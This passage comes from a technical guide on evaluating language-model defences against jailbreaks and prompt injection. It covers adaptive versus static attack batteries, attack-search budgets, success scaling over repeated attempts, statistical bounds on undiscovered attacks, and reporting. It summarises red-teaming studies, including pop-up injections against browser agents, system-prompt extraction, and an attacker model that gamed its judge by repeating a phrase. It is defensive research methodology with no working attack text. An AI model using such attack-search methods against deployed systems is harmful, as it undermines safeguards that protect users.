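| Zhang and colleagues | Browser agent with SnapGuard, a detector | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| Le and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with Llama Guard 3, a filter | 8.2% | 97.9% and 39.9% |
| Le and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the self-evolving defence | 3.1% | 17.8% and 7.8% |
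| Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B with Progent | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| Shkolnikov | Gemma 4 26B with text cleaning | 6% | 13% |

In *BrowseSafe++*, the agents also ranked differently under adaptive attack. Kimi K2 tied for the second-lowest static attack success rate among the seven agents but had the highest adaptive rate. The adaptive attacker had up to 64 attempts and the static attacker only one, so some of the increase could come from repetition. If the original injection had a 0.59 percent chance of succeeding against Kimi K2 on every attempt at every task, 64 independent attempts would succeed on about 32 percent of tasks, and on fewer if some tasks were harder than others. The adaptive attack succeeded more often than that, so repetition alone can't explain the increase for Kimi K2. For Sonnet 5, the same calculation gives up to 73 percent, more than the adaptive attack achieved,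 so the comparison can't show how much adaptation contributed.

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) found that defences appeared to give about three times as much protection against a fixed set of prompts as they gave against an attacker with only ten attempts.

Progent held up, but the test was weak because the adaptive attack was a single hand-written template that disguised the harmful action as routine. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the instruction, which would explain why the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the static one. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45 percent to 27 percent.

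Shkolnikov's two rates are too uncertain to tell apart, because the adaptive figure represents about four successes in 30 scenarios. The limit on actions is stronger evidence. Ordinary program code decides whether to allow an action based on where the instruction came from, not how it is worded. Shkolnikov proved that untrusted text can't authorise an action under these rules, and none of 12 adaptive attempts did. The proof covers every possible text, so this part of the system needs no battery of attacks. However, the proof assumes that the system labels each source correctly, and the rules don't stop an attacker from changing what the model writes.

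Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. Attacks on these defences were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Such designs suit only some tasks, but for those tasks a team can get more assurance from checking the design than from running more attacks.

The self-evolving defence did well without a fixed limit of this kind. In one run of 100 harmful requests, AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98 against the undefended model and on 10 against the defence. The median number of rounds per success rose from 3 to 11.5. Most of the early successes came while the defence's memory was still nearly empty. Testing such a system changes it, so the results depend on the order of the attacks. A team should reset the memory before each entry in the battery, or measure the first and later attacks separately.

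Retraining a detector on new attacks can look equally successful. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector called WARD, and the success rate of their fixed pop-ups against a browser agent fell from 87 percent to 0. But the detector then raised an alarm on 77 percent of harmless pop-ups, up from 1 percent. The test also used the fixed pop-ups, so it doesn't show how well the retrained detector would do against a new search for attacks.

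### Search procedures as battery entries

A team can include adaptive attacks in its battery by defining an entry as a search procedure with a stated budget. For example, an entry could let a particular language model revise its attack up to 50 times and count the request as lost if any version works. The entry's cell in the payoff matrix is then the share of requests on which the procedure succeeds within its budget. The definitions of shortfall and exploitability stay the same, with procedures as the attacker's strategies.

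One such entry can reach a huge number of attacks. Suppose an attacker has 20 techniques and three attempts, and can distinguish two kinds of refusal. A plan has one technique for the first attempt, one for the second attempt after each kind of refusal, and one for the third after each of the four pairs of refusals. That makes seven choices, so there are $20^7$, or 1.28 billion, possible plans. Poker portfolios have the same advantage, because the opponent can choose again at each stopping point. Even a pool of fixed prompts can become adaptive this way. For example, Shukla and colleagues' learners learned which of 70 jailbreaks worked on each model.

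A search can still miss a simple attack that works. *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive benchmark for prompt injection, sometimes reported lower success rates than a standard static attack. Its search started from existing attacks but had to return newly written text. A team should include the static attacks as starting points and allow the search to return them unchanged, so that its result can never fall below the best of them.

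Search takes many more queries than static testing, especially against strong systems. Testing a fixed prompt on 200 requests takes 200 conversations. A search limited to 800 queries per request stops early when it succeeds but uses all 800 when it fails. If it fails on 192 of the 200 requests, those failures alone take 153,600 queries. Long runs may also waste queries. Nasr and colleagues found that their search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries and that its results varied widely between runs, so several short runs may work better than a single long one.

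How well a model appears to resist attacks depends on the attacker used to test it. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents that shared notes as they searched for injections. Every model they tested was much less resistant to more capable attackers. They also tried Siren, which they describe as the only adaptive attacker that outsiders can reproduce, and it rarely succeeded even on older models. A low success rate with Siren could therefore be due to a weak attacker rather than a strong defence.

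Most researchers keep their attackers private to prevent misuse, so others can't repeat the tests on newer models. Even a team with its own attacker has to control what the attacker stores between tests. The agents in Kurakin and colleagues' system draw on a database of strategies, which the system updates after successful searches. A team that uses a similar design should save a copy of the database and start every test from that copy. Otherwise, models tested later will face a stronger attacker than those tested earlier.

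Budgets also affect comparisons between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing the number and arrangement of attempts. They recommend giving every attack the same number of responses. A team that compares systems should also use the same attacker, feedback and budget on each. A team that follows one system over time can keep an old attacker for comparison and use the strongest current one when deciding whether to release the system.

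A search also tends to find the judge's mistakes, because it keeps whatever scores well, including attacks that have only fooled the judge. A static attack benefits from such mistakes only by chance. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues saw their attacker learn to raise its score by repeating a phrase many times, which revealed nothing about the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. A team should also check a search's successes by hand before entering them in the table.

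### How success grows with repeated attempts

A system that resists almost every first attempt may do badly against a persistent attacker. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 under adaptive prompt injection in coding tasks. The last column shows what would happen if attempts were independent and had the same chance of success in every scenario.

| Attempts | Reported success | Success with equal chances |
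|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The reported rate grows more slowly, probably in large part because some scenarios are harder than others. The attacker succeeds on the easy ones in the first few attempts, so the later attempts are mostly on the hard ones. A team therefore can't calculate the success rate after 100 attempts from the rate after one.

Researchers have often fitted a power law instead. If $F(N)$ is the share of requests that still resist after $N$ attempts, a power law says that

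$$F(N) \propto N^{-\nu}$$

with a fixed exponent $\nu$. Every doubling of the number of attempts then removes the same fraction of the remaining requests. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, found that no fixed exponent fits. The study used an attack that makes many random changes to a harmful request and submits each version separately. The exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at somewhere between a hundred and a thousand. With an exponent of 0.1, doubling the attempts removes about 7 percent of the remaining requests. With an exponent of 2, it removes 75 percent.

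Biroli explains the change with a model in which each request $b$ has a barrier $E_b$, and one attempt succeeds with an average probability of $e^{-E_b}$. The share of requests that resist $N$ attempts is then roughly

$$F(N) \approx \left\langle \exp\!\left(-N e^{-E_b}\right) \right\rangle_b,$$

where the brackets denote an average over requests. If the barriers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the exponent keeps rising, approximately as $(\ln N)/\sigma^2$ when $N$ is large. A power law fitted to the first few attempts therefore overestimates how many requests will survive a long attack, which makes the system look safer than it is.

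Biroli tested this on two small Qwen models by fitting curves to at most 100 versions of each request and predicting the results for up to 10,000. The barrier model's predictions of the surviving share were typically within a factor of 1.25. The power law's predictions were off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the model and the judge.

The end of such a curve can also be misleading. Once attacks have succeeded on nearly every request, the hardest one determines the rest of the curve, and survival appears to drop exponentially. Biroli concludes that this sudden drop, which others had reported as a change in the law, comes from the limited number of requests. A team testing 200 requests should expect the same effect and put little weight on the last few that resist attack.

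These results come from open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and 400 requests from one benchmark. Most of the experiments added noise inside the model, which an outside attacker couldn't do. The main judge was also poor. When humans checked one model's answers, only 14 percent of those the judge flagged were harmful, although the barrier model also predicted well with stricter judges. The theory assumes independent attempts and doesn't describe an attacker who learns from each failure. A team that expects attackers to make 1,000 attempts should therefore test with 1,000 on at least some requests instead of extrapolating from the first 100.

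### What static attacks are still good for

Static attacks take little effort to run, and a team can run exactly the same ones on every version of a system. If an attack fails against version 1 but succeeds against version 2, the difference must come from the system or from chance, and a few repeat runs will usually show which. With an adaptive attacker, the difference could also come from a luckier search for attacks.

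Failing a static attack is conclusive once a person has confirmed that the system gave dangerous help, whatever the attacker's budget or skill. Passing proves much less because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, it means only that the test failed to show that the defence is broken. Static attacks therefore make a good first stage. A team can run them on every candidate system, reject those that fail badly and save the more demanding searches for the rest.

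Static attacks are no longer useful for comparing systems once every system passes them. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* dropped two standard benchmarks because the undefended models complied with only 0.7 and 2.2 percent of the prompts, so the defences had almost nothing to improve.

Searches can supply replacement attacks. Zhang and colleagues took pop-ups that a search had tailored to one model and used them unchanged on agents built on two others. The pop-ups' average success rates ranged from 84 to 95 percent, depending on the model and the type of agent. A team can therefore save the attacks that a search finds and run them later as static entries, as long as it keeps them out of the training data.

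## Estimating what the battery missed and reporting the result

However a team chooses its battery, the highest success rate it measures is a lower bound on what attackers could achieve. To estimate what the battery missed, the team can leave out some of its attacks and see how much the others miss. It can also calculate how many working attacks a random sample could have overlooked, and track how often testers still find new kinds of attack.

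### Leaving out whole families

The team first sorts its candidate pool into families of related attacks, such as ciphers or role-play. For each family $g$, it chooses a battery $B_{-g}$ from all the other families, using its normal method, and then runs the attacks in $g$. The extra success that the left-out family achieves on system $i$ is

$$h_{ig} = \max\Big(0,\ \max_{j \in g} S_{ij} - \max_{j \in B_{-g}} S_{ij}\Big).$$

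In the earlier table of six systems, treat A, B and C as three families with one attack each, and suppose the team can run two attacks:

| Family left out | Battery chosen from the rest | Largest $h_{ig}$ | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | 0.85 | System 1 |
| B | A and C | 0.85 | System 6 |
| C | A and B | 0 | Nowhere |

The best battery from the full pool, A and B, has no shortfall on any of the six systems, so its score doesn't indicate a problem. The table shows that if the pool had lacked just one of these attacks, the same method would have missed a weakness of 85 percentage points.

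The result describes the selection method and the pool rather than the final battery, which can draw on every attack family. It is also probably optimistic, because families that nobody has invented yet may differ more from the known ones than the known ones differ from each other.

Splitting the pool at random doesn't work nearly as well, because near-copies of the same attack end up on both sides. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured the difference for detectors of malicious prompts. The detectors were simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. Fomin scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one. The detector for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.996 with a random split, but only 0.912 when Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it. Across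 four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

The detectors had probably learned to recognise datasets as well as attacks. A separate classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6 percent of the time. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, 11 of the resulting 17 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts.

A test that leaves out families of attacks can still be too easy. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that extract a system's hidden instructions. It left out each of four families in turn, and the detector still caught 99.98 percent of the attacks with no false alarms. However, the harmless prompts in training and testing came from the same collection, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize that collection. A stricter test would also use harmless prompts from a new source.

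Composite attacks make families harder to separate. If a team groups variants by core strategy, a variant it leaves out may still share its persona and encoding with variants in the battery. To find out what would happen if nobody knew a particular encoding, the team has to leave out every variant that uses it.

The gap can be large even between two general-purpose attacks. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly defended open model. A genetic search, which recombines its most successful prompts, succeeded on 74 percent of requests without a safeguard and on 3 percent when a guard model screened the conversation. A language model that rewrote its own prompts succeeded on 19 percent against the same guard, with a thirtieth of the search budget. Testing with only the genetic search would have underestimated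 the language model's success rate by a factor of about six.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same search several times on the undefended model, and the runs succeeded on somewhat different requests, with a correlation of 0.62. A team should do the same before it concludes that a difference comes from the family, since two runs of one attack can give different results. It should also report each family separately. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a detector with an excellent overall score can miss most of one family at the alarm threshold a company uses.

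### What zero successes rule out

Timm and colleagues' random search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in 1,000 variants. If a share $p$ of all variants worked, the chance that 1,000 random draws would miss every one is $(1-p)^{1000}$. That chance is 5 percent when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003,$$

so the 95 percent upper limit on the share of working variants is about 0.3 percent. For $n$ draws the limit is roughly $3/n$, because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3, and statisticians call this the rule of three.

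In a pool of $10^8$ variants, 0.3 percent is about 300,000 working attacks. This assumes the sampler was equally likely to pick any variant, which is only roughly true because FAR.AI spread its draws evenly over the core strategies. A larger sample lowers the limit slowly. If only one variant in the pool worked, a team would have to test 95 million to be 95 percent sure of finding it.

The limit also assumes that the test recognises a working variant when it draws one. If the test flags a working variant only with probability $d$, the limit rises to about $3/(nd)$. FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6 percent of true successes, and a variant had to score 75 percent on 72 requests to count as universal. Assuming that the judge errs at its average rates and independently on each request, the consequences are:

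| True success rate of the variant | Average measured rate | Chance that the test flags it | Upper limit on the share of such variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 66% | 0.45% |
| 90% | 69% | 16% | 1.9% |
| 75% | 58% | 0.2% | No limit |

If all 1,000 variants had a true success rate of 75 percent, the test would have flagged about two on average and quite often none. The result of zero is therefore good evidence that nearly perfect attacks are rare in the pool, but very weak evidence that attacks just meeting FAR.AI's own definition of universal are rare.

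Timm and colleagues hand-checked 100 responses from each of two older models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no true successes, so the judge's miss rate on well-defended models is unknown. Reviewers at first labelled five of the GPT-5.5 responses as successes that the judge had missed, but they changed those labels on a second look. By the rule of three, fewer than 3 percent of responses from each model were true successes, with 95 percent confidence. This check doesn't depend on the automated judge, but it covers only single responses and can't show whether one unusual variant works reliably.

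Changing the judge can also change what counts as a miss. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used judges and notes that they define success differently, so one may count a response as a success when another does not. Anyone reporting a limit on the share of working variants has to specify which definition they used.

None of this applies to attacks outside the pool, and it is weak evidence about what a skilled attacker could do. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the expert's variants were universal 26 times as often as random ones. If the same ratio held on a model where 0.3 percent of random variants worked, nearly 8 percent of the expert's would. The expert's 500 variants also failed on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. This is useful evidence, but the rule of three can't be used to set an upper limit on other experts' success rates, because one person's choices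 aren't a random sample of what others would try.

FAR.AI also uses the rule of three to estimate costs. Timm and colleagues write that they are 95 percent confident that finding a universal jailbreak for one of the unbroken models, if one exists, would cost an attacker at least $14,200. This claim is too strong. If 0.3 percent of variants worked, a random search would need about 334 variants on average but would have a 26 percent chance of success within the first 100. The figure is better understood as a lower limit on the average cost of a random search with FAR.AI's tools.

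### Estimating the kinds that nobody has seen

Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest know that they have missed some species, and they can estimate how many insects belong to those species from the ones they have seen only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next observation is of a new type is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{N},$$

where $N$ is the number of observations and $f_1$ is the number of types that have appeared exactly once. To see why this works, remove one observation from the sample and ask whether its type appears anywhere in the rest. The answer is no exactly when the type appeared once, so $f_1/N$ is the share of observations that would have been new if they had come last.

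Suppose a red team collects 200 successful attacks and sorts them into types, 12 of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next success is of a new type is 12/200, or 6 percent. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for the error: with probability at least $1 - \gamma$, the estimate is within

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

of the truth. For 200 attacks and 95 percent confidence, that is 36 percentage points, and for 10,000 attacks it is 5 points. This is a worst-case bound and typical errors are much smaller, but a team with a few hundred successes shouldn't present such an estimate as a guarantee.

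*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods to fuzz testing, in which a program runs software on many generated inputs to find bugs. Each input is an individual and the behaviour it triggers is its species. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that if a search has found no bugs, the first bug would be a new behaviour, so the chance of a new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance that the next input exposes a bug. Böhme tested the estimates on six programs over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer concentrated on inputs similar to those that had already triggered new behaviour.

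A later study, cited in *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025), found that existing methods significantly underestimate the remaining risk when a fuzzer adapts in this way. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, question the usual assumption that inputs are independent and propose a simple check. Estimates of the total number of reachable behaviours often group the inputs into 15-minute blocks. Regrouping the same inputs into 60-minute blocks shouldn't change the estimate much, and if it does, the estimate is unreliable. A red team could run the same check by regrouping its findings by day or by tester.

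AI testers have begun to use such estimates for ordinary failures. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) considers a developer who tests an agent on realistic tasks and wants to know when to stop. A standard confidence limit is valid only if the sample size is fixed in advance, so it loses its guarantee if the developer checks it after every session and stops when convenient. The paper provides a limit that remains valid whenever the developer checks it or stops testing.

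The method works like a series of bets. To test whether the chance of a new type of failure is still at least 5 percent, start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 1.05 after each session without a new type and by 0.05 after each session with one. If the chance really is 5 percent, the average multiplier is

$$0.95 \times 1.05 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 1,$$

so the stake doesn't tend to grow, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Once it does reach 20, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the chance has fallen below 5 percent. That takes 62 sessions if nothing new appears, but a single new type undoes about 61 sessions of progress. Li and colleagues therefore average over many bet sizes and starting points, so that early discoveries do less damage.

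They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 types. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type was below 10 percent. With an imperfect automated judge and random human checks, it needed 8,943 sessions but only 896 human labels.

No one seems to have published an estimate of this kind for attacks. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) applies Good–Turing to the conditions a machine-learning system meets in use, again without an attacker. Red-teaming studies more often measure coverage of a fixed list, so even a search with full coverage may miss categories that are not on the list. For example, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories its search reaches and measures how far its attacks are from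 known ones.

Attackers don't sample at random, which makes the estimate difficult. When an attack works, others copy it, and the repeats in the record make new attacks look unlikely. Attackers also move to new methods when a company blocks the old ones. Li and colleagues' method can handle a test whose mix of tasks differs from real use, but only if the tester knows the ratio between the two, and nobody knows that ratio for future attackers.

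The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. Iyer and colleagues' 2,521 distinct attacks fall into 507 types, and counting each attack as its own type would usually produce more types that appear only once. Li and colleagues suggest counting a failure as new if the fixes for earlier failures wouldn't prevent it, which would suit red teams well. A team could apply this definition to attacks from its own random generator, where the sampling assumptions hold, and recompute the estimate as it tests. A low estimate would mean that more draws from the same generator are unlikely to reveal much, so the team should try a different source of attacks.

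### When developers train on the battery

Once developers tune a system against a battery, the battery's results partly reflect that tuning. Developers can estimate how much by testing attacks from other families. Suppose a company blocks twelve attacks that used to succeed on 20 percent of requests, and their success rate falls to 2 percent. If attacks from other families also started at 20 percent but fell only to 15 percent, most of the improvement is specific to the twelve.

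*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* provides a recent example, though a less clear one than its text suggests. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples that included attacks from RL-Hammer, an automated attacker that learns by reinforcement and had settled on two templates that worked. After the training, the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks fell from 33.3 to 19.6 percent, and that of an adaptive genetic search fell from 57.5 to 40.0 percent. Success on one unseen family of prompt injections rose from 25.7 to 30.7 percent, and the researchers conclude that the training failed to improve resistance to new strategies. But those two percentages would fit 36 and 43 successes in 140 cases, and a difference that small could easily be chance.

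Training on a narrow set of attacks helped on average, but an attack search still succeeded in 40 percent of cases. The researchers then rewarded the attacker for using strategies that earlier attacks hadn't covered. Over five rounds, the success rate of another unseen family of attacks fell from 50 to 20 percent with this reward and rose from 20 to 25 percent without it. This is weak evidence that diversity helps, because the two runs started far apart and ended close together. Teaching the model to check each action against the user's task made a clearer difference, cutting the average success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6 to 4.2 percent.

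Developers can also train against an attacker that keeps learning, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe this as the largest documented safety training run for a language model. They argue that collections of human or prompted attacks are too small, so models overfit to the patterns in them. OpenAI instead trained GPT-Red and a varied group of defending models against one another, rewarding GPT-Red for successful injections and the defenders for resisting them and finishing their tasks. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series, and in scenarios from a public contest it found more than human red-teamers did.

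OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train GPT-5.6 and to evaluate it, including on kinds of tests that differ from the training. These new scenarios show whether the model's resistance carries over to other tasks, but not whether it carries over to an attacker that uses different methods, since GPT-Red may miss some attacks that the model has therefore never trained against. Tests by people or by an independently trained attacker would be better evidence of how the model handles those attacks.

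### Reserves and replacement

A team should use different families of attacks to harden a system and to measure it, and should divide the families before starting either job. Developers can see and train on one set. Testers hold back the other and share only the overall results with developers. Dividing variants at random would put close relatives of the held-back attacks into the training data. *TRACER* (2026), a method for training models to resist prompt injection, was tested on attacks with new wordings but from the same families as its training attacks. The paper therefore describes the result as "robustness to known or family-matched attacks" and makes no claim about arbitrary ones.

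Secret attacks tend to become known over time, because running one on a company's hosted model gives that company a copy, and other people may discover it independently. As a rough comparison from software security, *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites an estimate that outsiders rediscover about 5.7 percent of privately held software flaws each year. At that rate, three quarters would still be secret after five years. Attacks on language models may stay secret for a much shorter time, because many people try variations on the same public techniques and automated searches make discovery easier for everyone. The survey also reports mixed evidence on whether finding flaws eventually depletes the supply. Researchers saw no clear decline in some mature software but did see one in OpenBSD, an operating system, after years of audits.

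Repeated use weakens a reserve even if nobody sees the attacks. Suppose a company builds 20 versions of a model, all with a true attack success rate of 10 percent on the reserve, and tests each on 200 requests. The lowest measured rate will typically be about 6 percent by chance. If the company releases that version and reports the 6 percent, it has understated the risk, even without training on the reserve attacks. It should use one set of attacks to choose a version and another to measure that version's success rate.

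Testers can use a reserve for one major release, then hand it to the developers for hardening and replace it with new families. At each changeover, they should run the old and new reserves on the same unchanged system. If the old one succeeds on 5 percent of requests and the new one on 12 percent, they know the new attacks are harder to resist and won't mistake the difference for a decline in the next version's security. They should also replace the reserve early if one of its attacks appears in public, or if the success rate of one reserve family suddenly drops while the others stay the same.

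### Wording the conclusion

Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails FAR.AI's Minimal Standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but that meeting the standard "does not guarantee a secure model". Other testers could copy this one-sided claim.

Other phrases in the same report go further than its evidence. It calls its attacks a "representative sample of jailbreaks", but the random variants represent only combinations of FAR.AI's 67 primitives, and the report excludes adaptive attacks. It also concludes that two models were robust to all the jailbreaks it tested, but the test showed only that no variant was flagged as universal. Some variants may still have succeeded on some requests.

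Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model against prompt injection. Such a comparison is easier to support than an absolute claim, as long as every model faces the same attacks with the same budget. Their claim that the model is highly robust depends much more on the conditions. In training, for instance, GPT-Red had a limited number of queries and could usually change only one tool response or a few unprivileged files. They also say that robustness remains far from solved.

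A reader can't interpret a success rate without knowing the conditions of the test. FAR.AI says that it sent requests directly to each model, mostly at high reasoning settings, with at most a scripted follow-up, and that it didn't test agents or check whether the harmful answers were accurate. A report should give this kind of detail, along with the judge's error rates, the number of attempts per request, and whether developers had trained their models on the attacks.

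The report should also separate measurements from projections. Microsoft's *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* offers a way to predict attack success over many attempts from a small test. It assumes that the share of requests for which every attempt has failed eventually falls as a fixed power of the number of attempts, but Biroli found that the exponent can keep rising. The report should therefore label a prediction for 1,000 attempts from a test of 100 as "projected" and name the statistical model used.

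These examples show how a team might word some common results:

| Result | Wording it supports | Wording it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| People confirmed that one attack succeeded on 60 of 200 requests | "At least one attack succeeds on about 30 percent of requests like these." | "Attackers succeed 30 percent of the time." |
| The best of twelve attacks succeeded on 4 percent | "None of our twelve attacks scored above 4 percent. Stronger attacks may exist." | "Attackers can succeed on at most 4 percent of requests." |
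| The test flagged none of 1,000 random variants | "With 95 percent confidence, our test would flag fewer than 0.3 percent of variants drawn this way." | "An attacker has less than a 0.3 percent chance of finding a universal jailbreak." |
| Leaving out each family in turn revealed gaps of up to 12 points | "Without one of the known families, our method would have missed up to 12 points." | "Our battery is within 12 points of the worst case." |
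| After retraining, the battery's success rate fell from 20 to 2 percent, and that of reserve families from 20 to 15 | "The new version resists the attacks it trained on. It resists other families slightly better than before." | "Retraining removed 90 percent of the risk." |
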